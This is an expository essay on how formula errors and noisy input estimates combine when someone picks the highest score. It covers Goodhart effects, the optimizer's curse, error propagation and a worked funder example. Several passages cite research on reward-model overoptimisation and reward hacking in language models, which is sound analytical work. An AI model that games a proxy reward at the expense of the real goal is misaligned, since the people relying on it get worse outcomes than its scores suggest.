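# Optimising a score computed from estimated inputs: how measurement noise adds to a wrong objective

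## The goal, the formula and the estimated score

A score is a number that someone uses to rank options. A charitable funder ranks programmes by estimated benefit per pound, and the developers of a language model rank its answers with a second model that predicts which answers people will like. In both cases someone writes down or learns a formula, fills it in with estimates and picks the option with the best score. Researchers in statistics, decision theory and epistemology study how such choices go wrong, and many recent test cases come from machine learning.

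The highest-scoring option can disappoint for two separate reasons. The formula may leave out or misrepresent part of what the chooser cares about, and the numbers put into it may be wrong.

### Two errors in one score

The goal, G, is what the chooser really wants from an option, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The specified objective, F, is the value that the formula would give if every input were exact. The score, S, is the value that the same formula gives with the estimates at hand. The chooser sees only S, and so optimises S. For any option,

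S − G = (F − G) + (S − F).

This holds for any numbers, since F cancels. The term F − G is the specification error, which remains even when every input is known exactly. The term S − F is the approximation error, which the estimated inputs add; when it is random, it is usually called noise. The subtraction makes sense only if the goal and score share a scale. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) sets the same condition for its own version, in which a proxy score equals human-judged quality plus an error.

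How the total error divides between specification error and approximation error depends on how the chooser defines the inputs. For example, a formula might use a programme's effect on the people it serves, when the only estimate comes from a trial in another country. Any difference in the effect between the two countries is then part of the approximation error. If the input is instead defined as the effect found in the trial, the same difference is part of the specification error, and the total is unchanged. The first definition is more useful because better measurement could then, in principle, eliminate S − F.

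### An everyday case: calories on a packet

A hiker has room for one more packet of food and wants the one with the most usable energy. The score is the calorie figure on the label. According to *Metabolizable Energy Value of Chickpeas and Lentils in the Human Diet*, the standard way to calculate that figure is to multiply the grams of protein, fat and carbohydrate in a food by a fixed energy value for each. These values, called the Atwater factors, have been used for more than a century.

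The factors are too high for nuts. *Metabolizable Energy from Cashew Nuts is Less than that Predicted* explains that the cell walls of nuts limit digestion, and some of the fat leaves the body unused. The review *A conceptual framework integrating mechanisms linking nut consumption and energy balance* cites a 2012 trial that measured 4.6 kilocalories of usable energy per gram of almonds, while the factors give 6.0 to 6.1. Exact inputs would make S equal F, but F would still overstate the energy the hiker gets from almonds.

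Even when the factors are exactly right for a food, the calorie figure is too low if the packet or portion contains more food than stated. *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector* collects several comparisons of stated with measured energy. Popular American snacks contained more energy on average than their labels listed, though for 96 percent of them the label was within 20 percent of the measurement. Among more than 1,000 Canadian foods, 14 percent exceeded the label by over 20 percent. In a 2011 American study of restaurant dishes, the stated energy was about right on average, but 19 percent of the dishes contained at least 100 kilocalories more than the menu listed. These comparisons measure the total difference between stated and measured energy, so part of it may come from the factors rather than from wrong quantities.

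The two errors can also partly cancel. Suppose a label lists 30 grams of almonds but the packet holds 35. At 6.0 kilocalories per gram, the formula gives a score of 180 for the listed weight and 210 for the true weight. The body gets only 4.6 kilocalories per gram, or 161 in total. The specification error is +49 and the approximation error is −30, so the label is 19 kilocalories too high. Weighing the almonds accurately without changing the formula would raise the error from 19 to 49.

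### An older version of the split

Alonso (1967), in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, drew this distinction for models of land use and traffic, separating "error of measurement" from "error of specification". His simplest example projects a population to 1980 from the censuses of 1950 and 1960, each accurate to about 1 percent, assuming that the growth of that decade repeats twice. Even if the assumption holds perfectly, the census errors leave the predicted change in population uncertain by 38 percent. If the censuses are perfect but the growth rate varies somewhat from decade to decade, the uncertainty is 14.5 percent. With both errors, it is 40.2 percent.

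Alonso's second comparison bears more directly on the choice of a formula. He compared a crude model that had a 30 percent error with a perfectly specified one that multiplied five inputs. When the inputs were accurate to within 10 percent, the perfect model had a smaller error, about 22 percent. He then supposed a country with poorer data, where each of the five inputs was off by 20 percent. The crude model's error rose to 40 percent and the perfect model's to about 45. A correct formula can therefore do worse than a rough one when it needs more inputs than anyone can measure well. Alonso said that the builders of the urban models of his day ought to find out whether their models had passed that point, but he did not claim that they had.

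### Optimisation pressure

Alonso's forecaster accepts whatever number the model yields, but someone who picks the highest-scoring of many options is partly selecting for favourable error. The chosen option's score is therefore too high on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Its size depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the choice favours high scores.

The simplest measure of pressure is the number of candidates. In best-of-n selection, the chooser draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so n = 1 means no pressure. Other measures suit other procedures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set a threshold and admit only system states whose metric reaches it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, keep only the top fraction of scores and let that fraction shrink towards zero.

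Machine learning researchers often prefer the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected options has moved from the distribution before selection. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits to Beirami and colleagues. The bound is about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000, so making the pool a hundred times larger raises it only about fourfold. It still grows without limit as n increases. The bound does not depend on which score ranks the candidates, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to compare reward models (the learned scores that rank a language model's answers) at equal pressure.

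The chooser cannot tell whether optimisation helps from its strength alone. Choi and colleagues point out that a good correlation between score and goal across all the options is not enough either. Stronger optimisation puts more weight on the high-scoring options, so the result depends on how good those options are. Two scores can have similar overall correlations with human judgement but differ among the high-scoring options, so that optimising one still yields gains at a strength where optimising the other no longer does.

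### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this happens into four kinds. In a regressional effect, selecting a high score also selects for favourable error, so the true value of the chosen option is lower than its score. In an extremal effect, selection moves to extreme cases, where the relation between score and goal found in ordinary cases no longer holds. In a causal effect, the chooser's own intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In an adversarial effect, another agent with different goals exploits the chooser's reliance on the score.

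The effects discussed here are regressional and extremal. Both can arise from selection alone, even if nobody tampers with the options or games the score.

Errors in the formula and errors in the inputs can each cause both regressional and extremal effects. Any error that varies between options contributes to the regressional effect. For extremal effects, Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, which is a measurement error. They also describe simplified relationships learned from a narrow range of cases, where the error is in the formula.

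Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead sorts failures by what the chooser has misunderstood: which variables influence which, the function that connects them, or the distribution of the random components. A mistaken function is close to specification error, but a mistaken distribution is different from noise, because a chooser can know exactly how noisy the inputs are and still have to use them.

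### The same words in learning theory

"Approximation error" already has another meaning in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well programs generalise from examples. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) divides the shortfall between a trained predictor and the best possible one into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the model class. For example, a straight line cannot follow a curve, however much data it is fitted to. Estimation error comes from fitting the model to a finite sample instead of the whole population. Optimisation error comes from a search that stops short of the best fit.

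So S − F, the approximation error in the identity above, is closest to estimation error in learning theory. The limits of a model class usually do not appear in the identity, because they restrict which options the search can reach without changing any option's score. The exception is when the score itself comes from a trained model whose class is too narrow to represent the goal. More data will not remove the resulting error, and it behaves like specification error.

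Maier and colleagues start from the learning-theory terms and arrive at something close to the identity. They argue that finite data change what a program is being trained to do, whereas a limited model class and an unfinished search only keep it from the optimum. Training uses the objective as computed from a sample, and the sample determines that objective for only some of the inputs the program will meet. They therefore regard estimation error as "a second source of misspecification", alongside the difficulty of putting human intentions into a formula. They define the discrepancy ξ as the objective computed from the sample minus the goal, which in the notation used here is S − G and combines both errors in one term.

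Papers on this subject often use a single term for the whole difference between the true reward and its proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats an estimated reward as an imperfect proxy because it is estimated from finite preference data, and divides it into a true and a spurious component. A single gap is enough to describe how selection acts on a given set of scores, because selection favours inflated scores whatever the cause of the inflation.

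Maier and colleagues conclude from the combined gap that harm is a plausible default and that developers need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. They rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which suggests that strong optimisation stays useful if very large values of the goal are more likely than very large discrepancies, but can become useless or harmful if the reverse is true. Nobody can write the goal down in full, so nobody can know the distribution of ξ in advance. For general-purpose AI systems, the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the formula leaves unconstrained.

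The step from an unknown distribution to a harmful default is the weakest one. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues note, and one error is easier to learn about than the other. Someone who measures an input twice, independently, can learn a good deal about S − F from how far the two readings disagree. Repeating the measurement reveals nothing about F − G, which requires observing the goal or something closer to it. Combining the two errors into one term hides this difference, which a chooser needs to know to decide where to spend effort.

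Repetition has limits for S − F as well. In one of their examples, a vision model learns to recognise insects from natural images and comes to associate them with foliage, so it may fail on an insect against an unusual background. Another thousand photographs taken among leaves would agree closely with one another but carry the same bias.

### Twenty programmes

The running example is a funder who must choose one of 20 programmes and takes the one with the highest score. The score is the number of people reached, times the effect per person, divided by the cost. The funder works in natural logarithms, which turn products into sums:

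ln(score) = ln(reach) + ln(effect) − ln(cost).

From here on, G, F and S stand for the logarithms in this example, so errors that multiply the score add to its logarithm. An error of 0.2 on the log scale multiplies a quantity by about 1.22, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.65. The invented figures below are standard deviations (SDs), which measure typical distance from the average.

| Quantity | SD in natural logs | What it stands for |
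|---|---|---|
| Goal, G | 0.5 | Real differences between programmes in the good done per unit of cost |
| Specification error, F − G | 0.3 | What the formula omits, such as effects that fade or people who would have found help anyway |
| Error in reach | 0.2 | Miscounted recipients |
| Error in effect | 0.5 | Small trials, or trials in other places |
| Error in cost | 0.2 | Incomplete budgets |

All five quantities are independent and normally distributed, so very large values are extremely rare. The errors average zero. Independence means that a good programme is no more likely than a bad one to have an error that makes it look better, and that an error in one input gives no hint of an error in another. Both parts of this assumption are convenient, but real data can break either. Choi and colleagues, for instance, allow the error in a score to vary with the goal. And if an enthusiastic manager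 overstates a programme's reach and understates its cost, the errors in those two inputs move together.

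## Finding how errors in the inputs combine in the score

The funder can estimate the size of the approximation error, S − F, before comparing any scores, using only the formula and the likely error in each input. Without this estimate, the funder may blame the formula for faults in the data. *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy* (Cole, 1969) similarly argues that nobody can evaluate economic forecasts properly without knowing how much of their error comes from the underlying statistics.

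### The first-order rule

Each estimated input is its true value plus an error, e. If the errors are small, each one changes the score by roughly its own size times the slope of the formula, f, meaning the change in the score per unit change in that input with the others held fixed:

S − F ≈ f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ.

The variance of a sum (its squared SD) is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Therefore

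Var(S − F) ≈ Σ fᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ fᵢfⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where σᵢ is the SD of the error in input i, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in inputs i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. What matters is the correlation between the errors, not between the inputs themselves. Large programmes usually cost more than small ones, but that adds nothing to the covariance unless mistakes about reach tend to go with mistakes about cost.

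The σ for each input can come from repeated measurement. If two people independently count the recipients of every programme, half the average squared difference between their counts estimates the error variance of a single count. Where nobody has repeated the measurement, the funder has to use judgement. If the funder knows only that a log cost is within 0.35 of the budgeted figure, and all values in that range are equally likely, the SD is 0.35/√3, or about 0.2. Figures from a few repeats are also rough, since an SD from ten readings is uncertain by about a quarter. The funder can find the slopes by calculus, or by changing one input slightly and recalculating the score.

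### Sums, products and ratios

Alonso applied the rule to two independent inputs, 10 ± 1 and 8 ± 1. The table follows his example and adds the ratio.

| Operation | Result | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 ± 1.4 | 8% |
| Difference | 2 ± 1.4 | 71% |
| Product | 80 ± 12.8 | 16% |
| Ratio | 1.25 ± 0.20 | 16% |
| Square of the first input | 100 ± 20 | 20% |

In a sum or a difference, the variances add. The difference has a large relative error because the same error of 1.4 is large beside a result of 2. In a product or a ratio, the relative variances add, at least approximately. (He printed 17 percent for the product, apparently because of a slip in taking the square root.) Squaring a measurement doubles its relative error because both factors contain the same error.

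Alonso concluded that model builders should add inputs where possible, multiply or divide them otherwise, and avoid differences, powers and correlated inputs. His advice on correlated inputs is too broad. A difference or ratio rises with one input and falls with the other, so positively correlated errors partly cancel. If the errors in 10 ± 1 and 8 ± 1 have a correlation of 0.8, the error in the difference falls from 1.4 to 0.6.

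The funder's score is a sum in logarithms, so every slope is 1 or −1 and the rule is exact. The noise has a variance of 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.33 and an SD of 0.57. Error in the effect estimate accounts for 0.25 of that variance, or 76 percent. Halving this error would reduce the combined SD to 0.38, while removing the errors in reach and cost would only reduce it to 0.50.

Correlation between the errors changes these figures moderately. When an enthusiastic manager overstates reach and understates cost, both errors raise the score. A correlation of −0.5 between them increases the combined SD to 0.61. If the records instead include the recipients and spending of a site that belongs to another programme, both inputs are too high and the errors partly cancel. A correlation of +0.5 reduces the SD to 0.54.

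Which input to improve also depends on the cost of better data. The rule implies that a small reduction in σᵢ reduces σ_S, the SD of the error in the score, at a rate of fᵢ²σᵢ/σ_S. Alonso divided the cost of improving each input by this rate. In his example, z = xy + w, with x = 100 ± 10, y = 50 ± 5 and w = 200 ± 50. Reducing an input's error by one unit costs $5 for x, $6 for y and 2 cents for w. The best purchase is y, at 8.5 cents per unit of error removed from z, against 14 cents for x and 28 cents for w, whose error is large but barely affects z. Returns diminish as an input improves, so Alonso advised repeating the calculation at small intervals.

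### When to simulate instead

JCGM (2008), a supplement by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology to its guide on measurement uncertainty, sets out when the first-order rule is safe. The rule always gives a valid SD for a linear formula, but a curved formula must be smooth near the estimates, and the terms the rule ignores must be negligible. Alonso was optimistic about curved formulas, citing unpublished reports by the statistician John Tukey which showed that the approximation is much better than people had thought. Alonso said the reports were no longer obtainable.

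The alternative is Monte Carlo simulation. The chooser assigns a probability distribution to each input, or a joint distribution to inputs with related errors. The chooser then draws a value for every input, calculates the score, and repeats both steps many times. The spread of the calculated scores replaces the SD from the rule. JCGM (2023), the committee's introduction to the guide, lists both methods among the guide's parts.

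Thresholds are one reason to simulate. Suppose a score equals a programme's estimated reach if that is at least 1,000 people, and zero otherwise. The true reach is 1,050 and the estimate has an error SD of 100. The score's slope at 1,050 is 1, so the rule gives the score an SD of 100. But about 31 percent of estimates fall below 1,000 and produce a score of zero, so the score's true SD is about 510.

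A denominator near zero causes worse problems. Suppose a programme spends 10 and saves 8, each with an error SD of 1, and the score divides its benefit by the net cost. About 8 percent of estimates put the net cost below zero, which reverses the sign of the score, and others put it so close to zero that the score becomes huge. If the errors are normal, the score has no mean or SD, so its average does not converge however many simulation runs are added. JCGM mentions the Cauchy distribution as an example and notes that an interval containing, say, 95 percent of the values still exists. A funder with such a score should report that interval or, better, change the formula.

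Large errors make the rule inaccurate even for smooth formulas. If the funder converts logarithms back to benefit per pound, the rule gives a relative error of 57 percent, but the exact figure is 63 percent.

### Bias from curvature

Noise can also shift the average score. Suppose the true effect of a programme is 1 and a trial is equally likely to estimate it as 2 or 0.5. The errors average zero in logarithms, but the average estimate is 1.25, which is 25 percent too high. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average output of a curve that bends upwards exceeds the output at the average input. For small errors in one input, the bias is about half the formula's second derivative (how fast its slope changes) times the error variance. The bias is negative where the curve bends downwards.

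In the running example, noise with a variance of 0.33 on the log scale multiplies the average raw score by e^(0.33/2), or about 1.18. The estimated benefit per pound is therefore about 18 percent too high on average, even for a programme picked at random. Selecting programmes by their scores adds further overstatement.

The bias does not affect the order of the 20 programmes, because the raw score and its logarithm rank them identically. It matters when the funder adds up raw benefits or compares their average with a fixed standard. It also makes a poorly studied group of programmes look better than a well-studied group that does equal good, because noise with an SD of 0.8 inflates the average raw score by 38 percent, against 8 percent for an SD of 0.4.

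The size of the bias depends on the units in which the errors average zero. If the errors in reach and effect are independent and average zero in raw units, the product of reach and effect has no bias. Dividing by a noisy cost estimate still adds bias, and a 20 percent error in cost makes the score about 4 percent too high on average.

Simulation does not necessarily remove this bias and may add to it. JCGM uses the average of the simulated outputs as its estimate, which it considers generally better than the plain calculation when the formula is curved. But this method treats the true input as a random quantity centred on the estimate. For the funder, it would raise the raw score by 18 percent, although that score is already 18 percent too high on average for given true inputs. The right adjustment depends on how much the true values vary between programmes, which the funder also needs to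 know to shrink the scores.

### Errors that every option shares

A ranking depends only on differences between scores, so an error that shifts every score equally does not affect it. For example, if the funder converts all costs at an exchange rate that is 10 percent off, every log score shifts by the same amount. For two options with the same noise SD, σ, the error in the difference between their scores has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between the two options' errors.

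Suppose all 20 programmes use the same kind of treatment and the funder bases their effect estimates partly on one trial. The error in each effect, which has an SD of 0.5, might then consist of a shared part with an SD of 0.4 and a separate part with an SD of 0.3. Only the separate part affects the ranking, so the noise in the ranking has an SD of 0.41 instead of 0.57. Using 0.57 for the ranking is right only if all the errors are separate, as the running example assumes. The shared part still matters when the funder asks whether any of the programmes is worth its cost.

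Shared errors in the formula cancel in the same way. If the benefits of every programme fade by the same proportion, leaving out the fading makes all the scores too high but does not change which programme comes first.

Errors don't cancel when they affect options by different amounts. Suppose the score is health benefit plus a weight times income benefit. Programme A has 10 units of health and 2 of income, and programme B has 6 and 7. With a weight of 1, B wins by 13 to 12. With a weight of 0.7, A wins by 11.4 to 10.9. The weight is the same for both programmes, but setting it too high raises B's score more than A's because B produces more income.

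### How a wrong formula changes the noise

Correcting the formula can change the approximation error as well as the specification error. Suppose the goal equals the input x, but the formula is x²/10. At x = 10 both equal 10, so the specification error is zero. If x is estimated as 11, the correct formula is wrong by 1, but x²/10 gives 12.1 and is wrong by 2.1. The formula rises twice as fast as the goal at x = 10, so it roughly doubles the effect of a small measurement error.

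The total error has three parts: the specification error at the true input, the measurement error passed through the correct formula, and the change in specification error between the true and the estimated input. The last part, the interaction, disappears if the difference between the formula and the goal does not depend on the measured input. When the formula omits a factor, the difference often meets this condition in logarithms. In raw units, a formula that is 30 percent too high and a measurement that is 20 percent too high give a score that is 56 percent too high, while in logarithms the two errors add.

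### Whether to add an input

When a formula leaves out part of the goal, the chooser can trade that specification error for approximation error by adding a noisy estimate of the missing part. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues for including such estimates. If a school's measured results are half reading and half arithmetic, then science, art and physical education count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them can be valuable. Manheim is concerned mainly with incentives, but anything left out of a score also gets zero weight when the score is used to choose among options.

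Whether the addition helps depends on how noisy it is. Take a new example in which the goal is the sum of two independent components. The funder knows one exactly, with an SD of 0.5, and the formula omits the other, with an SD of 0.3. If everything is normally distributed, the expected gain from picking the top score instead of a random option is proportional to Cov(G, S)/SD(S). Without the missing component this is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. With it, at equal weights and with a noise SD of s, it is

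0.34/√(0.34 + s²).

Adding the estimate improves the expected pick when s is below about 0.35 and worsens it above that. This threshold is slightly higher than 0.3, the value at which the new noise becomes as large as the error it replaces. Between 0.3 and 0.35, the fuller score is less accurate but leads to better picks because, unlike the simpler score, it responds to the second component.

| Noise SD of the new estimate | Change in gain at equal weights | Ideal weight | Change in gain at ideal weight |
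|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +17% | 1.00 | +17% |
| 0.2 | +10% | 0.69 | +12% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 0.42 | +7% |
| 0.5 | −11% | 0.26 | +5% |
| 0.6 | −19% | 0.20 | +4% |

The ideal weight for the new estimate, relative to a weight of 1 for the known component, is 0.3²/(0.3² + s²), the share of the estimate's variance that comes from real differences. This weight falls towards zero as the noise grows but never reaches zero, so adding the estimate with the correct weight cannot make the pick worse on average. This supports Manheim's case for crude measures, as long as they get small weights.

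At a noise SD of 0.6, the ideal weight is 0.20. Any positive weight below about 0.43 is better than leaving the estimate out, and any higher weight is worse. The funder therefore has some room for error, up to about twice the ideal weight.

The limit also depends on how noisy the existing score is, because an extra error matters less to a score that is already inaccurate. If the first component has a noise SD of 0.57, as in the running example, adding an equally weighted second component helps until the second component's noise SD reaches about 0.63.

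All this assumes that the new estimate's error is independent. Manheim warns against adding measures that people can exploit in the same way. For example, testing students in more subjects does not help if they cheat on every test. Unintentional errors can also be shared, so a second estimate from the same flawed survey adds less information than its apparent precision suggests.

### Longer formulas or several short ones

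Alonso generalised the trade-off by imagining a formula built one operation at a time. Each added operation reduces the specification error but increases the error from the data, and the best length is where the combined error is smallest. With poorer data, the best formula is shorter. Zarnowitz (1979), in *Information, Measurement, and Prediction in Economics*, likewise concluded that uncertainty in economic measures tends to grow with the amount and complexity of the processing.

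Alonso suggested combining many inputs by averaging several short formulas instead of using one long one. In his example, eight inputs each have an error of 10 percent. A perfectly specified formula that multiplies all eight has an error of 28 percent. Averaging four formulas that each multiply two of the inputs gives an error of 23 percent by his calculation (21 percent by the first-order rule), even though each formula has a specification error of 40 percent.

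The advantage depends on the four formulas being wrong in different ways. If their specification errors are correlated above about 0.3, the single long formula is better. The correlation could easily be higher than that when the short formulas all leave out the same important thing, and Alonso had no concrete case to show how often this happens.

### Equal weights and estimated weights

The chooser rarely knows the ideal weights. Regression can estimate them from past cases with known outcomes, but the estimates contain sampling error, which enters every score. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how much is lost by not estimating the weights. He standardised the inputs to the same SD, gave each the sign of its expected relationship with the outcome, and added them with equal weights.

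The table gives the correlation of each method's predictions with the real outcome. The regression figures are cross-validated, meaning the researchers tested the weights on cases they had not used to set them.

| Outcome | Cases and inputs | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.60 | 0.57 |
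| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes listed five studies, but two used the same 90 students and differed only in who made the human predictions. Another, on the value of artificial ellipses, has no cross-validated figure. The evidence against regression in his table therefore comes from two sets of students. In the remaining comparison, regression had 78 patients per input and clearly beat equal weights. This fits the simulations Dawes cited, in which regression needed as many as 15 or 20 cases per input to do so.

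Equal weights also beat the average human judge in all five studies. Even random weights with the correct signs did about as well as statistical models of the judges' own decisions. Dawes explained this by a "flat maximum", two other researchers' term for the fact that moderate changes in the weights barely change the resulting order. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated inputs with equal SDs, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The blogger Cook quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on later research in which equal weights were often better than fitted ones.

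In his best-known example, Dawes predicted a couple's happiness from two inputs, subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. In data from 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more. In a second sample of 27, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with rated happiness, while neither count alone was a significant predictor. A later study found a correlation of 0.81, but its participants rated their happiness after keeping the counts, which may have influenced the ratings. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking about happiness first.

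The case for equal weights is weaker when inputs overlap. Denver's police needed a new bullet, and policymakers could not agree how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers who advised them weighted all three equally and found a bullet that every party accepted. But injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so in effect one consideration counted twice. Dawes acknowledged that all but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other, and that any system of weights would have chosen one of the eight.

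These results do not justify adding every available input, because experts had selected Dawes's inputs and knew whether each should raise or lower the score. His equal weights also differ from those in the two-component example above, because he standardised the inputs first. Standardising the components in that example would give the smaller one more influence and reduce the tolerable noise SD from 0.35 to about 0.31.

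Dawes also judged the methods by their correlation with outcomes across all cases, arguing that most social choices are comparative and that correlation reflects ranks well. This argument is reasonable when a university admits a sizeable share of its applicants, but it is less reassuring when a funder picks one programme out of 20, given Choi and colleagues' finding about high-scoring options.

Equal weights may still be the practical starting point for such a funder, since regression requires past cases where someone measured the goal. Without such cases, the funder can at least give less weight to any input whose repeated measurements differ widely.

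## How much choosing the highest score overstates it

In the running example, none of the 20 scores is biased, so the error in a score averages zero for a programme picked at random. For the programme with the highest score, the error averages 0.96 on the log scale, so the score overstates the programme's benefit by a factor of about 2.6.

### Why unbiased estimates become biased

An estimate is unbiased if many estimates of the same option would average out at its true value. Suppose that two programmes do equal good and that each score is unbiased, but equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three times out of four, and a funder who picks the higher score then picks one that is 1 too high. Both scores are 1 too low the other one time in four, so the winning score is on average 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 too high.

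Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the truly best one. The score of c is at least as high as that of b, or the chooser would have picked b. The true value of c is at most as high as that of b. Therefore

S_c − G_c ≥ S_b − G_b.

Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the error on the right averages zero. The error on the left must therefore average at least zero, and more than zero if the chooser sometimes picks the wrong option. The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large.

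The highest of several unbiased scores is too high on average. A score is unbiased if repeated estimates of the same programme average out to its true value, but someone choosing a programme that scored 1.5 needs to know the average true value of all programmes that score 1.5. That average is lower than 1.5 because moderately good programmes are more common than outstanding ones, so many of the programmes with that score are moderately good ones whose scores were raised by error.

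The overstatement can also occur when the options don't form a list. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) considers choosing the decision with the lowest average cost in a sample. By Jensen's inequality, the chosen decision's sample cost is on average lower than its true expected cost. The paper relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does better on the data used to train it than on new data.

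### From oil leases to decision analysis

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971. According to *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988), they wanted to explain why oil companies had earned so little from Gulf of Mexico drilling rights bought in sealed auctions. Even if the companies' experts estimate a tract's value correctly on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it may pay more than the tract is worth or make a smaller profit than it expected. Economists call both outcomes the winner's curse. The model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports the engineers' hypothesis in a more general form.

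The evidence Thaler collected is stronger for disappointment than for outright losses. One analysis of 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969 found that 62 percent were dry and that the average lease lost about $192,000 at a discount rate of 12.5 percent. Another analysis of the same sales, using a lower discount rate and other different assumptions, found that the companies would have made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had reduced all their bids by some fixed proportion.

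Thaler also describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids in 48 auctions averaged $10.01, so the winner's curse more than offset the students' general tendency to guess too low.

Brown (1974) pointed out a bias similar to the one in auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one object. When one company estimates the value of many investment projects, those it adopts look too promising on average, because it rejects the ones with low estimates. Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision yields and what the decision maker expected.

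In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its present name, extended it to any ranking by estimated value and calculated how large it can be. They argued that decision analysts had not appreciated it, and that it might explain why some managers distrust the analysts' results.

### Three options of equal or different value

Smith and Winkler began with three options of equal true value, whose estimates have independent normal errors with an SD of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates the true value by 0.85 SD on average. The average overstatement is 0.56 SD for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It keeps rising with the number of options, but each extra option adds less than the one before.

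Differences between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, because the best option is then chosen more often and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler set the true values of the three options Δ apart, at −Δ, 0 and Δ. A simulation error made the disappointment figures in their 2006 paper wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed the problem.

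| Separation, Δ | Corrected disappointment | Figure in the 2006 paper | Right option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

When a chooser's options differ by one error SD, the corrected expected disappointment is still more than half an SD, even though the chooser picks the right option 73 percent of the time. The original figures implied that such a chooser could almost ignore the curse.

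### The normal case

The three true values in this example are fixed, but the funder's 20 programmes come from a population in which true values vary. This variation makes an exact formula possible. G and S are measured from their averages, and E is the total error, S − G. If G and E are independent and normal, the formula can be derived in four steps.

1. Split the goal into a part that the score predicts and a remainder: G = rS + R, where r = Var(G)/Var(S). This r is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the goal.
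2. With this value of r, the remainder R is uncorrelated with S. For normal variables, that makes R independent of S. Choosing a high S therefore favours neither high nor low values of R, and R averages zero for the chosen option.
3. The chosen option's average true value is therefore r times its average score.
4. The highest of n independent scores averages κ × SD(S), where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. It is 0.85 for three options and 1.87 for 20.

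Putting the last two steps together gives the chosen option's expected lead over the average option:

true lead = κ × Var(G)/SD(S).

Subtracting this from the lead in the score, κ × SD(S), gives

overstatement = κ × Var(E)/SD(S).

This is the normal model of the regressional Goodhart effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies it to reward models, with a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. The paper interprets the formula as meaning that optimisation is split between the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. It also proves that the formula holds approximately for noise with any distribution, as long as the true reward is normally distributed and the noise stays within a narrow enough range.

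In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward and smaller ones learned to imitate it, optimising against the smaller models first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The paper concludes that either the noise violated the model's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

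*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normal.

### Results for the 20 programmes

In the running example, the variance is 0.25 for the goal, 0.09 for the specification error and 0.33 for the noise. The scores therefore have a variance of 0.67 and an SD of 0.82. The table compares four ways of ranking the programmes. All leads are measured from the average programme, in natural logarithms.

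| Basis of the ranking | Lead in the score | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| The funder's formula, exact inputs | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| A perfect formula, estimated inputs | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| The funder's formula, estimated inputs | 1.53 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

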